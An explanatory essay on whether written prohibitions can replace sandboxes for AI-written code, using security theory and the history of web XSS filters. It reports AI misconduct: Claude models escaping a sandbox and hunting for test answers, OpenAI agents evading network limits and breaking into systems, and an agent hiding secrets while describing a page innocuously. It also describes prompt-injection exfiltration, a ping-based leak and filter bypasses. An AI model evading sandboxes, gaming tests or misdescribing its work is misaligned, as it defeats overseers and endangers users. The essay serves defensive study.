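# Can written prohibitions replace an enforced sandbox for code that AI models write?

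## Two ways to keep generated code from doing harm

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write web pages, scripts and commands on request. The software around the model often runs this code before anyone has read it. Agents, which are models that act through tools, repeatedly edit files, run commands and use the results to write the next command within a single task. Most of this code is harmless, but some could delete files, send private data to a stranger or open a security hole in a company's website.

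Developers have two broad ways to keep generated code from doing harm. They can give the model a prohibition, a rule in ordinary language about what it must not write or do. Or they can set an enforced limit, which software outside the model applies whatever the model writes. The usual enforced limit is a sandbox, an environment where code can reach only the files, network addresses and functions it has permission to use.

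A one-sentence prohibition is easier to add than a sandbox, which takes engineering and gets in the way of useful work. But security bodies mostly advise against relying on a prohibition in place of a sandbox. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) is an open community that publishes guidance on AI security. When it announced its latest list of risks, its board member Steve Wilson called for "enforceable controls" on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled. Wilson works for a security company and other security companies sponsor the project, which is a reason to look at the evidence as well as the advice.

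### From the model's output to the browser or shell

A model produces text. The surrounding software assembles its input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the contents of any files. Coding agents also load a context file, which contains standing instructions for the project. Any code the model then writes, such as a web page written in HTML, does nothing until other software passes it to a program that executes it, such as a browser or a shell (the program that carries out typed commands).

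Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can build a web page from anything its session can reach, including the user's code and data from connected tools. It saves the page as a file and uploads it to a private web address, where the user's browser opens it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uploads a new page made in response to a typed request without a permission prompt or automated review, though it does ask first in certain other cases.

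Developers can intervene at four points along this path. A prohibition acts while the model is writing, as one part of the text the model works from. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes Claude's context files as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises keeping them under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules. For blocking an action whatever Claude decides, it recommends a deny setting or a small program that runs before each tool call.

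After a model generates text, a filter can inspect or alter it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user of a system, which means checking its output before a shell or browser receives it. One standard technique, encoding, replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays without interpreting. Encoding suits a chatbot's reply, but it doesn't work when the user has asked for a working web page, because the browser would show the page's source code instead of the page.

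A person can approve or refuse code just before it runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that users accepted roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The 93% alone does not prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent proposes is presumably fine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also send approval requests to a second model, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A reviewing model does not become less attentive through boredom, but the decision is then made by a model again.

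A sandbox restricts what code can do while it runs, regardless of what the code looks like or why the model wrote it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. The boundaries also apply to any program that Codex's commands start, such as a package manager or a test runner. By default, commands that Codex runs on a user's own machine have no network access and can write only inside the current workspace.

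### A sales dashboard built from a folder with secrets

Suppose a user asks a model to build a sales dashboard as a web page and points it at a folder. The folder holds spreadsheets of orders and a credentials file with the password to the company's database and a key to its payment service. The model reads the folder and writes a page with charts and scripts, and a browser opens it.

The developer has prohibited the model from putting credentials in the page. If the model complies, the page contains nothing secret, and the user can send it to the whole company. But the model might copy the database password into a script so that the charts can refresh themselves. The prohibition then has no further effect, because no software checks the page against it, and no error message appears.

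Now suppose there is no such rule, but the browser blocks the page's connections to outside addresses. Websites can impose this with a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of restrictions delivered with the page. The password may still end up in the page, because the browser does not check for passwords, but a script that tries to send it to an outside server will fail. The script also cannot lift the restriction. In *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, Willison (2026) tried removing the policy, changing it and replacing the whole document from inside a sandboxed frame, and the policy stayed in force in both Chromium and Firefox. However, if the user emails the page to a customer, the customer can read the password in its source.

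The rule therefore covers what the page contains, while the browser setting controls where the page can send it. An enforced limit that replaces the rule has to apply earlier, when the model reads the folder. Codex lets users make chosen files unreadable, and its cloud version removes a project's configured secrets before the agent starts work. Anthropic makes the general point that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak out of it.

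However, a dashboard without a password cannot log in to a database for fresh figures. Anthropic's own pages avoid this problem because the claude.ai site fetches live data for them, through the viewer's account and with the viewer's permission. The page itself never receives a credential.

The same-origin policy, the barrier browsers put between websites, would not protect the dashboard. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of a Berkeley course textbook, gives the example of a user with a malicious site open in one tab and webmail in another. The policy stops the malicious site from reading the mail. W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, from the body that sets web standards, explains that, broadly, a page may not receive information from other origins but may send information to them, which is all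 that leaking a password requires. Banning sending would also ban links between sites, which the web depends on.

*Inside Claude Artifacts*, by the security firm Pluto Security, describes a test close to this example on Claude Code's published pages. The testers planted instructions in a document that the agent consulted while building a page. In 10 of 85 attempts, the agent copied the contents of a local secrets file (with made-up values) into a part of the page that never shows on screen, then published the page. The publishing service checked permissions strictly but did not check the page's contents. The testers also built a page that tried five ways of sending data to their own server, and the browser blocked all five.

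The figure of 10 in 85 measures the agent's general judgement under attack. It is not the failure rate of the rule "never put credentials in the page", because Claude's written rules for these pages did not mention the publisher's own secrets. They covered impersonation, fabricated records and fraudulent forms. Pluto Security suggests that users add a rule about credentials, but warns that an attacker can still get past it and gives no figures on how much it helps.

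Human approval did not look like a reliable safeguard either. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a person must click to approve a new page, but the model writes the description that the person sees. In one run, the model had hidden secret values in the page but described it only as a status page for core services.

### Harmful code and flawed code

People use "dangerous code" to mean two different things. Some code does harm when it runs, such as a command that wipes a folder or a script that posts a private file to someone else's server. OWASP describes a chat feature that turns requests into database queries. If a user asks it to delete every table and nobody checks the query, all the tables are deleted. Other code runs as intended but contains a flaw that someone else can exploit after its release. OWASP's examples include generated code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's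 input becomes part of a database command, and references to software packages that do not exist, which can lead developers to download malware.

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is the classic flaw of this sort on the web. An attacker gets a script into a page on a site the victim trusts, and the victim's browser runs it as though the site had written it. CS 161's *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)* explains that this defeats the same-origin policy, because the script has the trusted site's origin and can do whatever the victim can do there. The textbook's standard example is a social network that stores a post containing a script and serves it to everyone who views the post. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes the flaw to the receiving program, which fails to neutralise what a user typed before putting it into a page for other users.

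The sales dashboard could easily have this flaw. Suppose it lists customers' names, and one customer typed a script into the name field of the order form. If the dashboard inserts that name into the page without escaping it, the browser runs the script. The flaw can arise without any malice, and the page still passes every test that uses ordinary names.

A sandbox on the developer's machine does little about that. It would stop a command that reaches outside the workspace, but the flawed dashboard does nothing there that the sandbox would block. The sandbox also doesn't cover the company's website, where the dashboard runs with real customers and logins, although the website can set its own limits, such as a strict CSP. An instruction to treat customers' names as plain text is aimed at preventing the flaw itself, so written rules may help more against flawed code than against harmful code.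 It also follows that a model's record of obeying "do not delete files" is poor evidence about whether it writes secure web pages.

### Error, outside attack and misuse

Harm can start with the model, with an outsider or with the user. Anthropic divides harm this way in its account of how it contains Claude.

A model can do damage that nobody asked for by misreading the situation or pursuing the task too eagerly, like the dashboard model that embeds a password to keep the charts up to date. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that "nobody thought to write down". This is a problem for written prohibitions, because someone has to think of each one in advance.

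An outsider can steer the model through prompt injection, which is text that makes the model serve the attacker. The text can reach the model as data or in a request that someone has tricked the user into pasting. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. He attributes this to the way developers combine their own instructions and untrusted content in one prompt. Current models enforce no security boundary between the two. A note in one of the spreadsheets in the dashboard's folder could steer the model in the same way.

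Users can also request harmful commands themselves, out of malice or because they do not understand what the commands do. In these cases, it matters who controls the safeguard. A user can delete a prohibition from their own context file, but can also remove the sandbox by switching Codex to its full-access mode. An enforced limit restricts the model and the code but not the person who controls the settings, so companies often leave the settings to an administrator.

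Nobody has a good count of how often each cause leads to harm. In August 2026 practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list of risks for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Based on recorded incidents alone, it would have missed the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the numbers would look much the same if practitioners were overrating the threat. A developer who mainly worries about honest mistakes may reasonably accept weaker protection than one whose agent reads email from strangers.

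### How far the comparison with web security goes

Websites faced a version of this problem long before language models. Forums, social networks and webmail services display markup written by strangers. Their operators want to allow bold text and pictures but cannot read every post, and the browser will run anything it recognises as a script. The technical situation is nearly the same when a model writes the markup, down to the browser. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches prompt injection to a group of established software weaknesses that includes XSS and SQL injection. The web's decades of experience with both written filters and enforced limits are therefore relevant to model-written code.

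The match is imperfect, and some of the differences count against prohibitions. Singh and colleagues note that earlier surveys of web security generally assumed deterministic processing and clear trust boundaries. Language models offer neither. SQL injection can be prevented by sending the database its command and the user's data separately, so that the data is never treated as a command. David C argues that no equivalent separation exists inside a model, which only predicts the next piece of text, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A prohibition in the prompt is also text, in the same stream as the attacker's. David C wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model.

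Written prohibitions also have a big advantage over text filters, because a model can work with the meaning of a rule. A filter matches patterns, so it will miss a password in any form that its author did not foresee. A model can apply "never put credentials in the page" to a password in a spreadsheet comment or one spelled out in words. The model is also usually trying to do what its user wants, unlike a person posting malicious scripts on a forum. Forums prohibit such scripts too, but sensible operators don't rely on attackers to follow the rules.

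Models mostly follow written prohibitions. Pluto Security found that Claude's content rules held up well in practice, and better on more capable models, but concluded that such a rule has "a success rate rather than a guarantee". A success rate offers less protection against attackers, who can search for the cases where the rule fails, than it does with ordinary users, who run into those cases by chance.

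## What security theory says a rule must do to count as protection

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972) told the Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that existing systems offered limited protection against accidents and virtually none against a user who was trying to break in. On most machines, therefore, all users had the same clearance.

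Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to reach a file, a device or another program, and allows only what that program's user is authorized to do. It must run on every request, even those from the operating system. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can trust a check that the program can alter. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct. Anderson thought that operating systems, at 100,000 instructions or more, were already far too big to verify this way.

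### A prohibition and a sandbox against Anderson's conditions

A prohibition is never "invoked" in Anderson's sense, because no separate step compares the model's output with the rule.

In a long session, the rule may also disappear. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, a coding agent replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions containing 269 user constraints. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for features, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. These figures are approximate, because a model did the labelling and a second model counted somewhat more losses overall. The gap is still wide, and a plausible explanation is that an agent can work out the features from the code it has already written, but that code doesn't record what the user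 wanted left alone.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether agents stay within their limits when a summary replaces the full conversation. Agents never overstepped when they had the full conversation or a summary that kept the constraints, but they did in 87% of cases when the summary omitted the constraints. This is partly good news for prohibitions, since the agents obeyed the rules they could still read. Developers can also put a rule in the system prompt, which the software sends again with each request.

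A sandbox counts as protection only if it covers every route to the thing it protects. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports from experiments that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI attach access checks to individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused would go through the shell instead. A sandbox around the whole process closes that gap, because the operating system handles the write whichever tool makes it.

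Written prohibitions resist tampering poorly because an attacker's text enters the same stream as the rule and can contradict it. Li and colleagues also found that all three agents accepted a forged transcript entry as a message from the user when resuming a saved session. Forging an entry requires write access to the user's files, which most strangers lack but the agent may have. The browser's Content Security Policy resisted tampering much better in Willison's test, where a script inside the page could not remove it.

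Neither written prohibitions nor sandboxes do well on Anderson's third condition, that a protection mechanism be small enough to verify. Nobody can prove how a model with billions of parameters will apply an English sentence. Browsers and operating system kernels contain millions of lines of code, so an ordinary sandbox is also far too large to meet the condition. The sandbox still has an advantage because engineers can specify what it should block, look for errors in the code and fix them.

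Some researchers are trying to build agent monitors that are small enough to verify. *Tether* (2026) and *Agenra* (2026) both use Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that the actions a monitor lets through will satisfy its policy whatever the model proposes. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor correctly identifies each action.

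Those assumptions are hard to meet. *Tether* points out that the effects of a shell command are often unclear from its text. *Agenra* has to trust the ordinary Python code around its verified core, and the core can confirm that a reviewer approved an action but not that the reviewer was right.

### Safe defaults and small privileges

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, presented as warnings and not as absolute rules. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, which is close to Anderson's first condition.

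Another principle, least privilege, is to give each program only the access its job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Security engineers often call the most damage a program could do with its access the blast radius. For the sales dashboard, least privilege would mean giving the model the spreadsheets but not the credentials file. A prohibition leaves the blast radius unchanged, because the model can still read the password.

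The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny all access except what is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder justify it on the grounds that users soon complain if an administrator forgets to permit something legitimate, but ordinary use may never reveal that the administrator forgot to forbid something harmful.

Saltzer and Schroeder also describe "mistake-prevention" features, which closely resemble prohibitions. Many unprotected systems of the time had them, and they could work well enough that any remaining breach was probably deliberate. Saltzer and Schroeder still thought it would be wrong to claim that such a system provided any security, which is a strict use of the word. A developer who mostly fears honest errors may get nearly everything they need from mistake prevention, but should not expect it to stop an attacker.

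### Listing the bad or listing the good

Marcus Ranum, who designed early firewalls, argued for the principle of fail-safe defaults in his polemic *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). Two of the ideas he attacks are "Default Permit", which allows everything that no rule forbids, and "Enumerating Badness", the attempt to list everything harmful. Together they make a denylist. A typical antivirus package listed more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He argued that it would be easier to list the 30 programs and block everything else, which is an allowlist.

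Ranum had tried this for a client with a banking website. The client wanted to divert known attacks to a dead end. Ranum persuaded them instead to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reported that the site held up well, but its owners had the great advantage of knowing every address it was supposed to serve.

Critics replied that most people are not in that position. Miessler, in *markus ranum an idealist to a fault*, objected that administrators look after software that other people wrote and can barely get it patched. Carey Nachenberg of the antivirus company Symantec argued in Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans* that a complete and current allowlist is "all but impossible" to maintain, because users install millions of legitimate applications from hundreds of thousands of vendors. Symantec sold denylists,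 but the difficulty is real. Schneier, in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, thought allowlists suited restricted machines such as computers in hotel lobbies. He worried that elsewhere they would hand control to companies such as Apple, though he still expected them to spread.

Ranum argued that executives who say their company's network is too complicated to list can't be in charge of technology if they don't know what it is doing. This argument works better for a company's servers than for a coding agent, whose job changes with every request. An agent might need an image library for one request and a database client for the next. Each time the allowlist blocks something the agent needs, the user adds it, and the list grows.

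A long allowlist can permit the thing it was meant to stop. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places but let ping run without it. Ping tests whether another computer responds. To do this it has to look up that computer's address, and an attacker could use the lookup to send secrets out. Websites have had similar trouble with their allowlists of scripts.

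In form, a typical prohibition is a denylist. "Never put credentials in the page" permits everything else. But Ranum objected to software that recognises only the entries on its list. A model applies a rule by its meaning, so a short rule can cover as many cases as a very long list.

A written prohibition can help with unforeseen examples of a foreseen harm, but it helps less with a harm that nobody mentioned, such as a page that overloads the company's database by refreshing every second. The model may avoid that through general good sense, but not because of the prohibition. A developer could also write the rule as an allowlist, such as "use only these three spreadsheets and contact no outside address." This is probably better because it covers cases the developer never considered. But the model still has to apply the rule, and if it slips, the page goes out anyway. Safe failure, as Saltzer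 and Schroeder describe it, requires software that blocks whatever isn't explicitly allowed.

### Why no filter can judge every program

Developers might instead hope to inspect the finished code and reject anything dangerous. There is a mathematical limit on how well this can work.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no detector can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus, meaning a program that copies itself into other programs. If such a detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies. The program would do nothing harmful if the answer were "virus" and infect other files if the answer were "not a virus", so the detector would be wrong either way.

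Evans shows in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a perfect virus detector could also determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve in general. Evans takes any program, makes its file changes harmless by redirecting them to temporary copies, and attaches a virus to the end. The combined program infects files only if the original program finishes, so a virus detector would reveal whether it does. Rice's theorem extends the result beyond viruses to every question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others, such as whether a page ever sends the password anywhere.

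Evans says that the proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program, and that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. A filter can also reject everything it is unsure about. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the text of a program, so a filter can reliably enforce "this page contains no scripts" if it reads HTML exactly as the browser does, but the dashboard then loses its interactive charts. The theorem still applies if a second AI model replaces the filter, because the model is a program too.

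A sandbox avoids the problem of predicting what code will do by waiting until the code tries to open a connection and then refusing it. Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about how well watching behaviour can work. Cohen argued that precise detection by behaviour is also undecidable, because a virus uses the same services as legitimate programs. Even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that watches behaviour could not be perfect, provided that someone can define malicious behaviour precisely. In practice, both views lead to much the same conclusion, that software can stop an action with certainty, but only if someone has specified that action.

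### What a monitor can and cannot check

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a forbidden step. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

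This means that a violation has to happen at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can put it right. Write σ for a complete run of the program and σ[..i] for its first i steps. If σ breaks the policy, there must be some i for which

σ[..i] followed by τ breaks the policy, for every possible continuation τ.

Computer scientists call a policy with this form a safety property. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

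His standard example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read the file. It allows every step until then, and afterward it stops the program at the first attempt to send. With the dashboard, "reading the file" could mean opening the credentials file, and the monitor would not need to recognize a password.

The definition of "sending" has to cover every way a system can send a message. Schneider warns that there may be many, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The ping leak is an example of a definition that missed one.

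The ban also blocks more than the developer wants. After reading the credentials file, the dashboard could not even send a harmless map request. Ideally the monitor would block only messages that reveal something about the password. Schneider showed that no monitor of this type can enforce exactly that policy, because whether a message reveals the password depends partly on what the program would have sent if the password had been different. The monitor observes only one run, so it has to enforce a stricter policy that blocks some harmless messages too.

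A monitor is much less able to enforce a rule like "Do not deceive the reader," so an enforced control cannot replace the written prohibition. If the dashboard reports sales of $4 million, the browser takes the same steps to display the number whether it is true or false, so a monitor has no event to stop. Software could compare the number with a particular spreadsheet cell if someone specified the cell, but a chart of accurate numbers can still mislead people, for example by starting its axis at $3.9 million. A model can at least try to follow the rule, since it can partly predict what a reader would conclude.

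*Kairos* (2026) describes a newer kind of monitor that holds an agent's actions in a staging area and decides later whether to release them. It can enforce strictly more policies than a monitor that can only allow or stop actions. This would help if an agent deleted a folder and it then turned out that there was no backup. But whether an action is authorised often depends on the user's intent, which *Kairos* acknowledges nobody can fully specify in advance.

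### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that a model breaks the rule about credentials once in every 1,000 pages, and that each page is independent of the others. The chance that a single page is clean is 0.999. The chance that 1,000 pages are all clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 37%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

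If a model fails independently on one page in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 pages and over 99.99% over 10,000 pages. A company that processes many pages can therefore be almost certain to have a failure, even at a rate that one person might never notice. To keep the risk across 1,000 pages down to about 1%, the model would have to fail only once in 100,000 pages.

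The expected loss per page is the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure. Prohibitions reduce the failure rate, and sandboxes cap the cost. The table uses invented figures in which a leak costs $100,000 without a sandbox and at most $1,000 with a sandbox that holds.

| Situation | Failure rate | Cost of a failure | Expected loss per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only, ordinary use | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
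| Rule and sandbox, ordinary use | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 |
| Rule only, attacker who always succeeds | 1 in 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Rule and sandbox, attacker who always succeeds | 1 in 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In ordinary use the two safeguards multiply each other's benefit, which is a good reason to have both. Under attack the rule contributes nothing, and only the sandbox's cap limits the loss. The cap can fail too. If the sandbox failed once in every 1,000 leaks, independently of the rule, the expected loss in the second row would rise by only about ten cents. But someone who has just beaten the rule will probably try the sandbox next, so assuming independence is optimistic.

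The 63% figure assumes that mistakes are independent, which is generous even when nobody is attacking, because the same model working on the same folder tends to make the same mistake. Suppose one folder in 1,000 confuses the model every time and the others never do. A company that builds all its pages from one folder then has a 0.1% chance of any leak, but if it has the confusing folder, every page leaks. The average is still one leak per 1,000 pages. The 63% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of scale.

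A rule's failure rate in ordinary use is a very poor guide to how well it will hold up against attackers, because they choose the input and can look for the one case in 1,000 where the rule fails. They learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. Once they find wording that works, they can reuse it on everyone who runs the same model. Success rates in attack tests depend heavily on how hard the testers tried.

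Security engineers try to estimate how much work an attack would take. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities. They add that many protection mechanisms allow no such calculation, because an attacker has to find a flaw in the implementation and nobody knows how long that will take. A written prohibition is at least as hard to assess, because nobody can count the sentences that might cause a model to break it.

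### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, applies this older theory to agents. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforce security outside it. A well-behaved model leaves less for the other defences to stop, but security must not depend on its good behaviour alone. The argument applies to the model's mistakes as well as to attacks, because the monitor blocks a forbidden action whatever caused it.

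The paper analyses eleven real attacks and matches each to the security principles it violated. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have, and six involved excessive privileges. This is weaker evidence than a trial of working defences, because it is easier to find the violated principle after an attack than to build a system that follows all of them. Schneider also showed that a monitor cannot enforce information-flow policies exactly. Enforcement is even harder with a model because it mixes everything it reads. A cautious tracking system has to treat each output as though it contained every secret in the input, so it soon labels everything secret.

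*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that better models would still need enforcement from outside the model. The paper accepts that defences inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, but it says that natural-language instructions are ambiguous and that small changes to an input can still produce a forbidden action. Using a second model as the monitor brings back the same weaknesses, since nobody can prove that it will apply the policy consistently.

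The opposite worry is that capable models will break out of any sandbox. In a recent incident, OpenAI was running agents in internal tests with some of the model's safeguards turned off. The agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, then broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that the sandbox lacked complete mediation, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis seems right, but it is a bit too convenient as a defence of sandboxes, since almost any escape can be described afterwards as a failure of complete mediation. The paper concedes that complete mediation is difficult to achieve, particularly around large shared services.

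The paper's biggest concession is that specifying the policy remains an unsolved problem. A monitor needs rules in a formal language, but people state what they want in ordinary language, and an agent's needs change during a task. The rule "Do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which formal policy languages cannot express. Existing systems typically ask a model to translate the rule and do not validate the result. The paper calls for a way to check that the formal policy and the original sentence agree in every situation, but admits that any automatic check would itself be probabilistic.

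For the dashboard, a developer might translate "never put credentials in the page" into "the model may not open the credentials file". A sandbox can enforce that version every time. But if a colleague has pasted the database password into a comment in one of the spreadsheets, the model can still copy it into the page without breaking the formal rule.

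## Twenty years of filters against malicious web scripts

Evans's proof does not establish how close a filter can come to judging every program correctly. Websites that display text from strangers have tested this for more than twenty years.

A browser parses a page by turning its text into a tree of elements such as headings, images and scripts. When a page breaks the rules of HTML, the browser repairs it, and different browsers have made different repairs. A filter that checks the text has to predict which tree the browser will build, and these repairs make that difficult.

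### The MySpace worm

MySpace, a social network, let its members decorate their profiles with HTML. In October 2005 a member named Samy Kamkar got a script past its filter, and he later explained how in *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm*. The filter seemed to allow only a few kinds of element, mainly links, images and layout boxes. It rejected script elements and the attributes that run code when someone clicks. But MySpace let members write style rules, which normally set colours and fonts, and some browsers also ran scripts inside them. The filter also deleted the word "javascript", but some browsers still recognised the word when Kamkar broke it up.

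When someone viewed an infected profile, the code added Kamkar to that person's list of heroes and copied itself into their profile, according to a mailing-list post by rSYN (2005). MySpace then fixed the vulnerability.

The filter's developers assumed that scripts appear only in certain places. Their filter was already close to an allowlist for page elements, so the usual advice to list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden would not have been enough. A permitted element could still carry a style rule, and the developers had not anticipated everything a browser might do with one.

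MySpace continued to patch individual holes. Internet News' *MySpace Hit by QuickTime Worm* describes a later worm that spread through a video file containing a script. The company then added another filter. In Dark Reading's *MySpace Hacker*, the researcher kuza55 complained that MySpace's fix for a different flaw seemed to block only his own demonstration. His attack used unfinished fragments of markup, and he doubted that an allowlist would have stopped it. He recommended rejecting all unclosed tags.

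Researchers collected these tricks in public catalogues. Robert Hansen, who wrote as RSnake, published one of the best known, and SonarSource's *mXSS Explained* is a more recent example. Catalogues help people who write filters, because they can test every entry. They probably help attackers more, because an attacker needs only one entry that the filter's writer overlooked, and no longer has to discover it.

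### Filters built into browsers

Many websites never fixed their XSS flaws, so browser makers tried to protect users. They concentrated on reflected XSS, in which the victim follows a link that contains a script and the website copies that script into the page it sends back.

Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008) explains how Internet Explorer 8 filtered malicious scripts. The filter searched each outgoing request for anything resembling a script. If it found something, it built a pattern from that text and searched the returning page for a match. It then replaced a character in the matching text so that the script would not run, and the browser displayed the rest of the page as usual. Hansen (2008), who had helped to build the filter, said in *XSSFilter in Internet Explorer 8.0* that it would protect users from "the vast majority of real world XSS attacks".

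Microsoft's filter searched the raw text of the page before the browser parsed it. Bates, Barth and Jackson showed in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (2010) that an attacker could get a script past the filter by using an unusual character encoding, which the browser decoded and the filter did not. The filter also flagged text that the browser would never have run. To limit these false alarms, Microsoft turned the filter off when a user moved between pages of the same site. An attacker could therefore inject an ordinary link that filled the page, wait for the user to click it, and deliver the script on the next page.

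The filter could also create security holes in safe websites. If an attacker put a copy of a page's own code into a link, the filter would treat the page's code as if it had come from the link and disable it. Bates and colleagues used this to break the style rules that kept outside applications in their own area of a Facebook page. An application could then draw a convincing fake login form on facebook.com, even though Facebook had no XSS flaw.

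David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava presented related attacks in April 2010. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw*, the affected sites included Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's own Bing. The Pwnie Awards, which mock the security industry's failures, noted that the filter had enabled XSS on otherwise secure sites for nearly a year. Microsoft had warned in its 2008 account that a filter which altered the wrong character, such as a quotation mark, could let an attacker open a new hole.

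Bates and colleagues proposed running the filter after the browser had parsed the page but before it ran any script, so that the filter could use the browser's own interpretation of the page. Of the 145 reflected XSS flaws they examined from a public collection, 96.5% were of a kind their design covered. Google adopted the design in Chrome as the XSS Auditor, with no measurable loss of speed.

The XSS Auditor failed too, even though it used the browser's parser. Like its predecessor, it could not tell whether a script had come from the link or had been in the page all along. This let an attacker learn the contents of a page that only the victim could see. The attacker put guessed text in a link and watched whether the filter blocked the page, which meant the guess was right. A filter that only disabled the suspicious script leaked less this way, but it let attackers switch off a site's legitimate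 code. Braun, in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack*, described how Chrome revived that problem by making disabling scripts the default. Sepez (2019) wrote "Once detected, there's nothing good to do" in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, the notice of the filter's removal.

Microsoft had already removed the XSS filter from its Edge browser in October 2018. Lawrence (2018), in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter*, wrote that a browser filter could address only one of the four classes of XSS, and that attackers could test their work against it before using it, while fixes took weeks or months to reach users. In April 2018, an update to Edge accidentally made the filter check navigation within a site and ignore navigation between sites. While dealing with the bug reports, the team decided that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits.

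Chromium's *XSS Auditor* records that Google disabled its filter on 5 August 2019 and removed it for Chrome 78. According to the security company Sophos, Vela Nava, by then a security engineer at Google, said his team had found no evidence that the filter stopped any XSS. That is a poor result for nine years of work, though it does not prove that the filter stopped none. Apple kept the filter until 2021. Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, described its benefit as "small (perhaps nonexistent)". Firefox never had one. The browser makers directed websites to defences such as CSP instead.

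Some other filters of the period let the attacker's script run but tried to stop it from sending data out. Bates and colleagues explained why this would not protect a bank's customers. The script could log into the attacker's own account at the same bank and save the stolen information there as a mailing address, for the attacker to read later. Limiting connections to other websites would not prevent this, because the script would need to contact only the bank's website. In their test, that website had room for at least 400 bytes.

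### Markup that changes after the check

Websites still needed to accept formatted text from strangers, so they used sanitizers, which remove the dangerous parts of HTML and keep the rest. By 2013 it had become very hard to get an ordinary script past a good sanitizer. In *mXSS Attacks*, Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues bypassed sanitizers with markup that contained no script when the sanitizer checked it but acquired one when the browser rewrote it.

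Browsers can convert a parsed page back into text, for instance when a script reads the contents of an element. The new text may differ from the original, because the browser might drop quotation marks it treats as unnecessary or turn a coded character back into the character it stands for. If the browser then parses the new text, part of an image's description can become a script. Heiderich and colleagues called this mutation XSS.

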